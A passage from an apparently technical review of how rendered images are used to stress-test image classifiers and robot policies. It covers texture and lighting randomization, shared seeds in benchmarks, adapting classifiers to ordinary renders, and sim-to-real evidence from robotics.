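Texture seems an obvious thing to randomize because a render's surfaces are among its least realistic parts. To test the effect of changing texture but not shape, Leclerc and colleagues covered eight objects with seven animal skins, from cow to zebra, and rendered the 56 combinations in various poses. On images that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly with the original texture, each skin cut accuracy by 90 to 95%.

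The network's answers usually depended more on an object's texture than on its shape. The pitcher was an exception, and the network most often labeled it "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

Texture is thus both a rendering setting and one of the main cues this network uses, so randomizing it this freely would cause failures at every pose and under every draw. If the tester rendered only upturned mugs, the failure would persist over hundreds of textures and look like strong evidence that the pose was to blame. Including upright mugs could lead the tester to miss a real effect of pose. Upright accuracy would be only 5 to 10%, so the drop from upright to upturned mugs could not exceed 10 points, however much the pose hurt.

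This problem is specific to testing. Tobin and colleagues could train on flat colours and checker patterns because their network could learn to ignore them. A fixed classifier does not learn during the test, so rendering a mug with zebra stripes only adds a second unusual setting to the image.

One remedy is to draw only textures that real members of the class have. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of robots that follow instructions, gives each object a set of physically plausible finishes, such as ceramic, glazed or brushed metal. A classifier test could screen textures as well as objects, by checking accuracy at the ordinary pose for each texture and discarding those on which the network already fails. This keeps the pose test interpretable but leaves reliance on texture unexamined.

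### Shared seeds in robot benchmarks of 2026

Recent robot benchmarks routinely reuse random draws when comparing policies, which are trained programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Mind2Act World* (2026) gives each randomized test case two seeds. The task seed determines the objects, their layout and the goal, and the environment seed determines the clutter, the table and floor materials, and which of six types of lamp is used. The clean and randomized versions of a case share the task seed, so they differ only in the surroundings, and every policy is tested on the same randomized scene. A test of pose would instead keep the environment seed and turn the object over.

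Some benchmarks change one property at a time. Zhao and colleagues use a shared seed to keep object placement and the robot's configuration fixed, then change only the lighting, only the objects' surfaces or only the table's material. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) has separate switches for lighting, blur, camera shake, table material and furniture texture, which a tester can turn on alone or in any combination.

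*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also pairs its episodes, giving each randomized episode the same seed and starting position as its unrandomized counterpart. But each of its three difficulty levels changes several things at once. The low level alters textures and lighting, the middle level adds camera and material changes, and the high level adds lens distortion, a recoloured robot and, where space permits, distracting objects. On tasks that chain several skills, the policy XR-1 succeeded 75.1% of the time without randomization, then 71.1%, 57.7% and 39.5% at the three levels. The pairing makes the decline credible, but we can't tell how much of the last 18-point drop came from the lens distortion, the robot's colour or the distracting objects.

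These results have the same problem as the lighting levels of Alcorn and colleagues. Diffusion Policy fell from 1.8% on those tasks to 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.0%. This loss of less than 2 points isn't evidence of robustness, because the policy scored close to zero to begin with.

A paired comparison needs the same random draws in every condition. *Labimus* (2026), which simulates a humanoid robot in a chemistry laboratory, adds lighting and texture changes to a standard condition to attribute lost precision to each. Each test episode picks one of about 50 layouts at random. Unless the conditions reuse the same picks, one condition could get harder layouts by chance, and the resulting loss of precision could be mistaken for an effect of the lighting.

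Paired comparisons also assume that difficulty affects both things being compared equally. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) models the difficulty of each random configuration and makes this assumption only for paired comparisons. In the invented table, the assumption is that a dim lamp lowers the scores for the upright and the upturned chair by the same number of points. That is nearly true for classifier A but far from true for B.

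*RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots obey different instructions in the same starting scene, and keeps a scene only if a scripted expert can carry out every instruction in it. Of 1,006 candidate scenes, 566 passed. This precaution would carry over well to a classifier test, where people would be asked to name the object in each draw at the unusual pose. If a lamp leaves the upturned chair too dark for anyone to recognize, the classifier's failure there is not evidence of reliance on pose.

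The approach also works without a simulator. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) tested real robots by changing a white tablecloth to a brown one while keeping the objects, layout and lighting fixed. Before every trial, an operator lined the objects up with a stored reference picture. Average success over six tasks fell from 78.3% to 76.7%. With ten fixed arrangements per task, those figures would correspond to 47 and 46 successes in 60 trials. *ATOM-Bench* chose tasks on which the policies already did well, so the small drop applies only to easy tasks and one new colour.

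### What the draws leave unchanged

More draws make the average more precise, but they cannot remove an effect that is the same in every draw. The gap under any one draw is the sum of the pose's effect on photographs, whatever the renderer adds at the unusual pose in every render, and an amount specific to that draw. Averaging shrinks only the last of these. For classifier A, going from 4 draws to 400 would reduce the standard error of the gap from 1.8 points to about 0.2. But if missing surface detail widened the gap by 10 points in every render, the average over 400 draws would still be about 10 points too large.

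Test images can share many rendering properties. In the test by Alcorn and colleagues, every picture had the same plain background and white light from directly above, which varied only in strength, across three levels. The meshes averaged 9,908 triangles. Randomizing more settings would vary the background and the light's colour and direction, but not the meshes. Surfaces would still lack the scratches, dust and wear of real objects unless someone had modelled them.

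A tester can also vary the rendering software, which the test images would otherwise share. Leclerc and colleagues built *3DB* around the Blender graphics program but let users substitute another engine, such as the more physically accurate Mitsuba. If a gap appeared under both engines, a quirk of one engine could not explain it. Both engines would still use the same 3D models, however, so any flaw in a model's shape or surface would appear in both sets of images.

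## The case for adapting the classifier to ordinary renders first

Even in randomized testing, a classifier trained on photographs is tested only on renders, so its errors may come from unfamiliarity with renders. Ordinary-value adaptation addresses this by training the classifier on ordinary renders first. If it then fails on upturned chairs, unfamiliarity with renders in general is a poor explanation, because it has already learned to label renders of upright chairs.

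The tester gathers many 3D models for each class, sets some aside, and trains the network on renders of the rest at ordinary values only. The tester then renders the held-out models at ordinary values, to check that the training worked, and at unusual values, to measure the gap. The test uses held-out models because a network can memorize the particular chairs it trains on, perhaps from a distinctive fabric, and so recognize those chairs upside down without recognizing upturned chairs in general. The tester should also choose the training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), by accuracy on ordinary renders alone, because choosing them by accuracy on upturned chairs would tune the network to the test.

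### What adaptation can and cannot remove

Screening keeps only the objects for which the classifier loses little accuracy on renders. Adaptation tries to reduce that loss without dropping any objects, so the bowl that Leclerc and colleagues' classifier usually missed in renders could stay in the test.

The invented chair from the screening argument shows the intended effect of adaptation. Its margin started at 3. Rendering reduced it by 1.5, and turning the chair over reduced it by 2. Suppose that after adaptation, rendering reduces the margin by only 0.3.

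| Upturned chair | Lost to rendering | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 1 | right |
| Render, before adaptation | 1.5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| Render, if adaptation helps in every pose | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |
| Render, if adaptation helps only upright chairs | 1.5 | −0.5 | wrong |

In the third row, the classifier now gives the same answer for the render and the photograph, so the render can fairly stand in for the photograph. In the last row, the classifier has learned what a rendered seat and backrest look like but has never trained on the rendered underside of a chair. It would score well on upright renders and still fail on the upturned one because of the rendering. Adaptation thus makes the classifier familiar with renders in general, but a tester can't assume that it removes rendering effects that appear only at unusual values of a factor such as pose.

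The table also assumes that the loss from turning the chair over stays at 2. Training on upright chairs alone could raise it, because that training doesn't penalize the network for relying on parts that are visible only when a chair is upright. The test would then cause some of the reliance that it measures.

### Eleven models and five factors

Ibrahim and colleagues released the fullest version of this test in 2022, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2023. They took 50 objects for each of 54 categories from 3D Warehouse, an online library of 3D models, and placed the rendered objects in front of photographs. They varied position, pose, size and light colour, each as a single number with 101 equally spaced values. They also varied the background, using 25 photographs, five each of sky, water, city, home and grass. The roughly 7 million images consist of 1.1 million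 in which one factor varies, 3.1 million in which two vary, and 2.7 million with random combinations of all five. The main results use the first group.

The 11 pretrained models include a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and an MLP-Mixer, each in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million photographs. The others learned without human labels, except CLIP, which trained on over 400 million captioned images. For both linear evaluation and full fine-tuning, the team trained for 10,000 steps at each of six learning rates and kept the rate with the best accuracy on validation images at the ordinary values.

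CLIP's results show why classifiers needed adapting to ordinary renders first. CLIP can classify without further training by comparing a picture with a phrase such as "a photo of a chair". Used this way, it scored 30.1% on ordinary renders, and rewording the phrase left accuracy between 25% and 31%. When the pose varied, it scored 16.0%. Accuracy that starts at 30.1% cannot fall by more than 30.1 points, so this 14-point drop is weak evidence of how much pose matters. With a new final layer, CLIP reached 72.2% on ordinary renders, and with full fine-tuning 81.9%. Some of that improvement came from learning the 54 categories, which CLIP had previously matched by name alone, rather than from getting used to renders.

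The table gives averages over all 11 models on held-out objects. Ibrahim and colleagues report the gaps. Adding each gap to the accuracy at ordinary values gives the accuracy when that factor varies.

| | Linear evaluation: gap | Linear evaluation: accuracy | Full fine-tuning: gap | Full fine-tuning: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values | | 72.3% | | 82.7% |
| Pose varies | −42.03 | 30.2% | −49.99 | 32.7% |
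| Background varies | −26.17 | 46.1% | −22.09 | 60.6% |
| Size varies | −22.69 | 49.6% | −20.20 | 62.5% |
| Position varies | −5.79 | 66.5% | −6.36 | 76.4% |
| Lighting colour varies | −2.08 | 70.2% | −3.22 | 79.5% |

The contrast between the rows is the best argument for attributing the gaps to the factors rather than to rendering. The same renderer made all the images and the same adapted networks classified them, yet changing the colour of the light lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points, while changing the pose lowered it by 42 or 50. A remaining weakness on renders in general would also have lowered the ordinary accuracy, so it would largely have cancelled out of the gaps. Rendering could explain the pose gap only if it did extra damage to unusual poses, as in the last row of the chair table, and hardly any extra damage under coloured light.

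Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the networks' original training. Developers routinely shift and recolour training photographs to add variety, which imitates changes in position and lighting colour, but no simple operation on pixels can show the back of an object. If they are right, the differences between the gaps come from the models trained on photographs, not from the few thousand steps of adaptation.

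The ordinary accuracy of 72.3% or 82.7% still leaves many errors, but rendering need not be the cause. After full fine-tuning, the models labelled 94.9% of the training objects correctly, so they could fit the renders well, and the remaining 12-point difference is a typical drop for new objects. There were probably only 270 held-out objects, five per category, because most of the individual scores at ordinary values are exact multiples of 1/270. A score of about 80% on 270 pictures has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so differences of 2 or 3 points between models mean little, although comparing two adaptations of one model on the same objects is more precise.

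### Whether full fine-tuning hurts robustness

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that, compared with linear evaluation, full fine-tuning improved accuracy at ordinary values but hurt robustness. The gap, their measure of robustness, did widen for pose, and its average over the five factors widened slightly, from −19.75 to −20.37. But the gaps for background and size narrowed, and average accuracy with varied values rose for all five factors. For background it rose 14.5 points, from 46.1% to 60.6%, while accuracy at ordinary values rose 10.4 points.

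The pose gap widened by 8 points because accuracy rose by 10.4 points on ordinary poses and by only 2.5 on varied ones. Anyone choosing a network to deploy on these renders would prefer the fine-tuned one. The wider gap shows that training on ordinary poses mostly improves recognition of ordinary poses, which is a weaker finding than a loss of robustness. Expressing the gap as a share of the starting accuracy changes the comparison again. A loss of robustness does fit three of the 11 models, whose accuracy on varied poses fell after fine-tuning. The ImageNet-1k ResNet-50, for example, dropped from 35.1% to 30.3%.

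For a stress test, the larger problem is that the two procedures produce different results for the same photograph-trained models. The measured loss when the pose varies is 42 points with one procedure and 50 with the other, and this 8-point difference comes entirely from the adaptation. The difference can be larger for individual models. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21k has a pose gap of −35.5 under linear evaluation and −46.7 after fine-tuning.

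The extreme case is MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of photographs. Under linear evaluation it labelled only 21.1% of ordinary renders correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its average gap was the smallest of all, at −7.2, which could make it look like the most robust model. After full fine-tuning it reached 73.3% on ordinary renders and had the widest average gap, at −30.5. Requiring adaptation to reach a stated accuracy on ordinary renders first would have excluded the linear result.

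Fine-tuning also makes the models look more alike. Excluding MAE, the pose gaps range from −35.5 to −52.9 under linear evaluation, a spread of 17 points, and from −46.4 to −56.4 after fine-tuning, a spread of 10. Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as the models' robustness converging. For someone comparing particular models, this means fine-tuning has erased some of the differences the test was meant to measure.

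### Training on the unusual values too

A classifier might fail on upturned chairs after adaptation because the chairs lie in such deep shadow, or at such odd angles, that no classifier could name them. In a relevant experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let every training object appear at unusual values in a share of its images, raised that share from 5% to 95%, and measured the gaps on new objects, one factor at a time.

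All the gaps shrank, so the varied renders do contain enough information for a network to learn from. But the team estimated that closing the gaps required a share of varied renders of half or more, and at 50% the gaps for pose and size were still large. Training that varied all five factors together reduced the pose gap the most and did not reduce the lighting colour gap, which was small from the start.

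Full fine-tuning usually had smaller drops than linear evaluation when the training images varied a lot, and larger drops when they did not vary at all. Fine-tuning seems to make a network better at whatever range of values it trains on, and that range is narrow when the training images show only upright chairs.

These varied-training runs serve as a control, much as the human viewers did in Ollikka and colleagues' test. They do not measure the original classifier's reliance on pose, because training on upturned chairs changes the network. They are also weak evidence that ordinary photographs supply too little variety, since probably fewer than half of all photographed chairs are at unusual angles. The results were much worse when only some of the objects or classes varied during training.

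### How much of the network to adapt

A tester who wants to remove only the rendering shift should change as little of the network as possible. Work on object detectors supports part of this advice. In *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017) trained detectors on simple renders of ten objects and tested them on photographs. In one version, they froze the feature layers, which were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and trained only the later layers. In another, they trained every layer.

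The scores below are for InceptionResnet, one of their feature networks. They are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds, outlines and classifies objects.

| Training | PtGrey camera | Asus camera |
|---|---|---|
| Renders, features frozen | 0.725 | 0.617 |
| Renders, all layers trained | 0.374 | 0.000 |
| Photographs | 0.764 | 0.719 |

To see why, the team made 1,000 pairs of images, each consisting of a photograph of a real object and the same photograph with a render of the object laid over it in the same pose. They then compared the network's features for the two images. The features were close together with the frozen, photograph-trained layers, but further apart after training on renders. The network had learned to treat renders as a separate kind of image, which an audit has to avoid. Letting the detector settle before unfreezing the features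 did not prevent the damage. The PtGrey score ended at 0.426 when the team unfroze them after 400,000 steps and at 0.709 when they waited 1.2 million steps, both below the score of the frozen version.

Later detection studies found the opposite. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues trained car detectors on renders with random textures, lights and viewpoints. On real driving photographs, one detector scored 78.1 out of 100 with all its layers trained and 66.4 with its feature layers frozen, and another scored 71.5 and 69.4. In *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022), retraining every layer worked best, and training only the last part of the detector did worst, by at least 5 points. In *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024), freezing even the first stage of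 the feature layers lowered performance significantly.

Tremblay and colleagues suspect that the variety of their renders explains the difference, since it lets full training adjust the weights usefully. The HoloLens study credits the quality of its training images. If variety makes full training safe, ordinary-value adaptation is close to the worst case for full training, because it deliberately holds pose, size, background and light at one value each. This is an inference from detectors to classifiers, and the detectors were trained on renders to work on photographs, whereas the adapted classifier is trained and tested on renders. The inference still counts against full fine-tuning in an audit.

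#### Adjusting only the normalization

A much smaller change is to leave all the weights alone and correct the network's sense of what is average. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal signal a as

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the signal's average and σ its spread. During training the network stores estimates of both, and it uses the stored values afterwards. Suppose a signal for fine surface detail has an average of 10 and a spread of 4 on photographs, and an average of 6 and a spread of 2 on smoother renders. A render with the value 8 has more detail than most renders, but the stored photograph statistics turn it into −0.5, below average. Statistics computed on renders would turn it into +1.

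*This dataset does not exist* (2019) describes the correction for a network trained on generated images and used on real ones. Unlabelled images of the new kind pass through the network, which updates its stored averages but not its weights. For a test on renders, these images should be renders at ordinary values rather than the test images, because statistics computed on upturned chairs would absorb part of the effect of the pose.

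The evidence that this works is weak. *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* (2024), a study of classifiers trained on images from the Stable Diffusion generator, reports only a slight gain in accuracy from letting the averages keep updating, and casts doubt on normalization as the explanation for the difference between synthetic and real images. The closest test on renders is less favorable. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained networks on rendered images of a satellite to estimate its orientation, then tested them on photographs of a physical model. The error is an angle in radians, and random guessing gives an error of about 2.21.

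| Adaptation of an ImageNet ResNet-50 | Renders | Photographs, soft light | Photographs, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|
| New final layers only | 1.03 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| New final layers, statistics recomputed on renders | 1.39 | 2.06 | 2.11 |
| New final layers, last stage of the network trained too | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 |

Recomputing the statistics raised the error on every kind of image, including the renders used to compute them. The weights of later layers may have adjusted to the old statistics and no longer matched the new ones. Dolgov's task is estimating an angle, so the result may not apply to naming objects. The correction also can't be applied to many current networks, because transformers usually normalize each image by itself and store no averages.

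#### Adapting the early layers

Another choice is to train the first layers and freeze the rest. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of a network at a time on a small set of labelled images from a new distribution. The best block depended on what had changed. For blurred or noisy images it was the first block, which beat full fine-tuning by almost 3% on a standard set of corrupted images. For new subtypes within a known class it was a middle block. When a misleading feature was correlated with the label in the original training data, as hair colour and gender were in a set of celebrity photographs, it was the last layer.

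Their mathematical analysis suggests why full fine-tuning could widen a pose gap. They study a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), in which the matrix B turns the picture x into features, φ is a fixed function applied to each feature, and v weights the results. If the new pictures differ from the old in only a few respects, training B alone can adapt the network to those differences from few examples while keeping what it had already learned. Training B and v together also fits the new pictures, but it changes v to suit them, and the network gets worse on pictures unlike any in the small training set. In a stress test, the small set would be the upright renders, and an upturned chair would be unlike any of them. Some of the 8 extra points of pose gap after fine-tuning could come from this kind of forgetting, though the proof covers only an idealized case.

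If rendering shift mostly affects surface detail and light, it resembles the blurred and noisy pictures, and training the first block should remove it without changing the later layers, which handle larger shapes. This would be the most attractive form of adaptation for an audit, but no rendered stress test seems to have used it. Lee and colleagues' results also give a reason to be careful with linear evaluation. It trains the fewest weights, but they are in the layer that was best to retrain when the problem was a misleading cue, so it may alter the model's use of cues more than their small number suggests.

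Until someone compares these options on one set of renders, a tester can adapt the same model in two or three ways and report all the gaps. In Ibrahim and colleagues' results, the pose gap is large under either method, so the choice of method hardly affects the conclusion that the adapted models depend on pose. The choice matters more for lighting colour, where the gaps are −2.08 and −3.22, because the difference between methods is large relative to the effect.

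### No photographs in the comparison

Ibrahim and colleagues used only rendered test objects. Testing the same models on photographs of the same categories would show whether they can still recognize real objects after adaptation, and whether they have the same pose gap on photographs as on renders. Without that test, high accuracy on ordinary renders shows only that the network can label such renders.

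*Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on 1,300 synthetic images to identify where an object lies in a picture, then tested them on the same task with photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. All five models reached 96% to 100% accuracy on the synthetic images. On photographs, Qwen2-VL rose from 39% to 60% and LLaVA-NeXT from 30% to 43%. CLIP rose from 12% to 100% on the synthetic images but stayed at 22% on the photographs. Judged by the synthetic scores alone, CLIP would seem to have adapted perfectly, even though its gains did not carry over to the photographs.

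Confidence is no better a guide. Dolgov used rendered images to set error ranges around each estimate, meant to contain the true orientation 90% of the time, but on photographs under harsh light they contained it 9% to 15% of the time.

Adapting a classifier on renders can improve its accuracy on real objects. In *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026), training on renders of 6,000 other objects raised accuracy on real 3D-printed objects from 35.9% to 59.7% for ResNet-50, and from 61.8% to 76.5% for DINOv2, a model that learned without labels. But printed objects usually have one plain material, so they may look more like renders than a real sofa does.

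Adding a photograph arm need not take much work for the ordinary values, since photographs of upright chairs are plentiful. The tester can run the model on them before and after adaptation and discard any adaptation that lowers the score. Linear evaluation on new categories has no score from before adaptation, but the tester can train a second final layer on photographs of the same categories and compare the two layers. Lepetit and colleagues' matched pairs are another check, and they would work for unusual poses too if someone photographed the objects in those poses.

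### Who decides what is ordinary

Ibrahim and colleagues wanted their ordinary values to mimic how objects usually appear in photographs, but they also say they chose the values arbitrarily. In their results, a value is ordinary because it dominates the training renders. The two meanings probably agree for pose, since upright is common in both photographs and training renders, but they may not agree for background, because one background served as the ordinary value for all 54 categories. If it was a lawn, a boat on water counted as a departure from the ordinary, although photographs of boats nearly always show water. The background gap of −26.17 therefore measures how badly the adapted models cope with backgrounds missing from their adaptation data, rather than how much the original models relied on the backgrounds in their photographs.

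The choice of which renders count as ordinary can change the measured gap, as results from *PUG* show. Its animals collection has 215,040 renders of 70 animals, with every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera directions. The *PUG* team trained a ResNet-50 on some values of a factor and tested it on the rest. Training on medium-sized animals gave good accuracy on small and large ones, while training only on small animals gave worse accuracy on the other two sizes. A tester would therefore report a larger size gap if "small" counted as ordinary than if "medium" did, even with the same animals and renderer. The number of training backgrounds also mattered. The network scored 80% on 14 new backgrounds after training on 50, and much less on 34 new ones after training on 30.

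The test would serve its purpose better if each factor took several ordinary values drawn from photographs of each class. The classifier would then train on boats on water and cars on streets. But the background would again predict the label, so the classifier could learn the shortcut that the test is meant to detect.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent tests compare newer models' features without first adapting the models to ordinary renders. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* found that DINOv3 was the best of the models it tested at segmenting images from new viewpoints, and attributes this to DINO models being trained to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.

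*PoseBench* (2026) does include real images. It scores, from 0 to 1, how well a model's features pick out images that show an object in a similar pose, first with template images alone and then with real ones. DINOv3 scored 0.912 on templates and 0.692 on real images, and CLIP scored 0.904 and 0.634. Some models changed rank between the two tests. The original DINO scored slightly higher than DINOv3 on templates (0.918) but lower on real images (0.626). DeiT III, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, beat EVA-02 on templates (0.879 to 0.851) but lost to it on real images (0.524 to 0.609).

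## Whether randomization removes the rendering shift: evidence from robotics

Adapting a classifier to renders and testing it on more renders cannot show how it would have done on photographs. Robotics experiments allow a comparison with reality, though in the opposite direction, because engineers train a network on renders and then run it on a real table with a real camera. If randomizing the rendering settings removed the whole rendering shift, the network would do as well on real images as on new renders. Whether it does depends on how finely the engineers measure success and which settings they randomized.

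### Detectors trained only on renders

In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight simple shapes, including a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism. Each detector estimated its object's position on a table from one webcam picture. Because the crude textures in the rendered training images were random, a detector could recognize its object only by size and shape. The test used 480 photographs, 60 of each real object: 20 with the object alone, 20 with other objects on the table and 20 with the object partly hidden. The average error was within 1.5 cm.

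The error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training pictures and roughly three times that on real ones, and the paper describes the detectors as still overfitting the simulation. Yet when a robot used two of the most accurate detectors to pick objects out of clutter, it succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts, presumably because a gripper can tolerate an error of a centimetre. Counting only successful grasps would therefore have missed the remaining rendering shift.

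The team then varied the number of texture sets and training pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the error on real images rose significantly when there were fewer than 1,000 distinct sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 pictures worked about as well as 10,000, which suggests that new textures helped more than new arrangements of the objects. But the runs with fewer textures also had fewer lighting conditions, so it's unclear how much of the increase in error came from the textures.

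With enough renders, detectors that started from random weights did nearly as well as those that started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, which the team had expected to be necessary. The randomly initialized detectors gave the best result in 13 of the 24 combinations of shape and test condition. Starting from ImageNet weights mainly reduced the amount of data needed, since those detectors were fairly accurate after 5,000 renders and kept improving up to about 50,000. The randomly initialized detectors had never been trained on a photograph, so they must have learned everything they used on the real table from crude renders.

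A last set of runs removed one kind of variation at a time. The table gives the average error on real images in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving other objects out of the training images barely increased the error when the test object appeared alone, but quadrupled it when other objects were present. So the value of randomizing a setting depends on whether the test varies that setting.

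In 2018, Tremblay and colleagues tested domain randomization on street photographs. They made 100,000 cartoonish, randomized renders from 36 car models, with unrelated photographs as backgrounds and floating shapes as distractors. They compared these with Virtual KITTI, 2,500 careful renders designed to resemble KITTI, the photographs taken from a moving car that they used for testing. Three detectors scored 78.1, 71.5 and 46.3 out of 100 after training on the randomized renders, and 79.7, 64.6 and 36.1 after training on Virtual KITTI. Two of the three detectors scored higher with the randomized renders, but there were 40 times as many of them.

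Removing the variation in lighting lowered the score most. A detector that scored 73.7 with everything randomized scored 67.6 with a fixed light, 69.0 without random textures on the cars and 71.5 with half as many textures. Removing the floating shapes lowered the score by only about one point. These scores slightly overstate the method's performance, because the team stopped training when the score on the test photographs levelled off and reported the best results. All the detectors also started from weights trained on photographs.

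The best detector trained on random renders scored 78.1 on KITTI, about 18 points below the 96.4 of a detector trained only on 6,000 real KITTI photographs. Further training on those photographs raised the first detector to 98.5. Part of the 18-point gap comes from differences between the sets of scenes rather than from rendering. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that their random scenes lacked regularities such as rows of parked cars. A detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs that includes cars, scored only 56.1 on KITTI without further training, so moving from one collection of photographs to another lowered the score more than moving from random renders to photographs.

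### Humanoids that open doors and walk to objects

The policies of 2025 and 2026 control whole robots, and researchers train them with much more realistic renderers. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors using an ordinary colour camera on its body. They simulated five types of door with random sizes, hinges and latches. They took surfaces from a library of realistic materials and lit the scenes with 5,233 "dome lights", panoramic images that cast light from every direction.

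To measure what the visual variety contributed, they trained versions of the policy with less of it. Each success rate in the table comes from 120 trials on doors the policy had not trained on.

| Surfaces in training | Random dome lights | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | no | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Random solid colours | yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
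| 10% of the materials | no | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of the materials | yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All the materials | no | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All the materials | yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

With all the materials in use, fixing the lighting lowered the success rate by 12.5 points on the push door, 25.0 on the pull door and 8.3 on the push bar. The paper's text gives the loss as 15 to 30%, which fits the two lever doors if the percentages are relative to the original success rate. The solid-colour row is roughly the 2017 recipe. Realistic materials raised success by 15 to 18 points over that row, and most of the gain came from the first tenth of the material library.

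Xue and colleagues don't say whether these trials took place on real doors. They were probably simulated, because the bottom row matches the success rates reported for the policy at the end of its simulated training, and 18 cells of 120 trials would mean 2,160 attempts by a physical humanoid. In separate trials on real doors, the finished policy succeeded 83% of the time, about the same as in simulation, so the full recipe was enough for this robot on these doors. We don't know how the grey-trained policy would have done on a real door.

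Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, also trained a humanoid, using phone scans of a real laboratory and apartment. They rebuilt these spaces by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can draw it realistically from any viewpoint. They matched the virtual camera to the one on the robot's head, then slightly varied the lighting and the camera's position, angle and focal length while rendering the training pictures.

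In a simulated laboratory with perturbed lighting and camera, the robot walked successfully to an object 41% of the time when trained without randomization. The success rate was 48% when training randomized only the camera, 87% when it randomized only the lighting, and 90% when it randomized both. The test perturbed the same settings that training had varied, so the results show that the policy learned to tolerate those disturbances, but not how common they are in a real laboratory.

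Wang and colleagues ran the complete system on the physical robot, but not the versions with less randomization. The tests took place in the two rooms that the training data reproduced, with the furniture rearranged. Over six kinds of task in the laboratory, the system succeeded in 95 of 120 real trials (79%) and in 76% of 6,000 simulated ones. The agreement is impressive, but the renders had the unusual advantage of showing the test rooms.

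### Ten thousand trials at a real table

The largest test on physical robots gives a different ranking. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 real trials with a vision-language-action model, a robot policy adapted from a vision-language model. Two robot arms performed five tasks at a table, such as pressing a bell and stacking two bowls, using a single colour camera. For each task, the model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations with one or more of five properties randomized. They tested each version on the real table with the original scene and with changed tablecloths, lights, objects or clutter.

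The middle column below shows the average of the published real-world success rates over the five tasks. The right column shows the pooled results of the trials in which the team changed the real lighting.

| Randomized in training | All real trials | Real lighting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 8% |
| Clutter on the table | 8% | 9% |
| Lighting | 13% | 17% |
| Wall and table textures | 15% | 17% |
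| Camera position | 21% | 26% |
| Table height | 27% | 32% |
| All five | 38% | 45% |

Moving the virtual table up or down by at most 3 cm helped about three times as much as randomizing the lights. Even when the team changed the real lighting, policies trained with varied table heights succeeded about twice as often as those trained with varied lighting. The paper attributes this to spatial variety strengthening the link between what the camera sees and how the arm moves. A simpler mechanism probably also contributes. One camera gives little direct information about depth, so a policy trained at a single table height can learn to estimate distance from where objects appear in the image. If the real table is a centimetre higher or lower than the simulated one, the gripper will consistently miss.

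Appearance still mattered once the geometry varied, and randomizing all five properties worked best. The paper's figures for combinations of three properties are less dependable, because the appendix counts for the bell task contradict the main table. Redrawing the background in every frame instead of once per attempt added between 2 and 13 points on the real table, while doing the same for the lights added at most about 2.

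Two other results from the same study make it harder to tell how much the images matter. More realistic rendering raised real-world success, with little further gain beyond a medium setting. Further training by trial and error in an unrandomized simulator, after the model had learned from demonstrations, raised its success on the real table from 5.6% to 33.4%. With randomization during this further training, success reached 42.8%. The simulator's images were unrandomized both before and during the training that reached 33.4%, so the 28-point gain came from a more competent policy. When a simulation-trained robot fails in reality, the cause may be a weak skill that the new images merely exposed.

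### Generated video and random textures

In October 2026, Huang, Ai and colleagues reported in *RoboRender* that generated video works much better than standard randomization. Their system starts from a simulated movement and keeps the rendered image of the robot and the depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera. A video generator then adds a realistic scene that fits this geometry, following a written description of the materials, lighting and surroundings. The movement stays the same, so the simulator's record of the robot's actions still matches the new video.

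Researchers trained the same kind of policy on plain simulator images, on images with random textures and lighting, and on generated video. Each policy then attempted eight real-world tasks, ten times each. Their average success rates were 10%, 20% and 71%, respectively. In the pick-and-place tasks, every policy faced the same object positions, so the trials were paired much as they are in simulated benchmarks with shared seeds.

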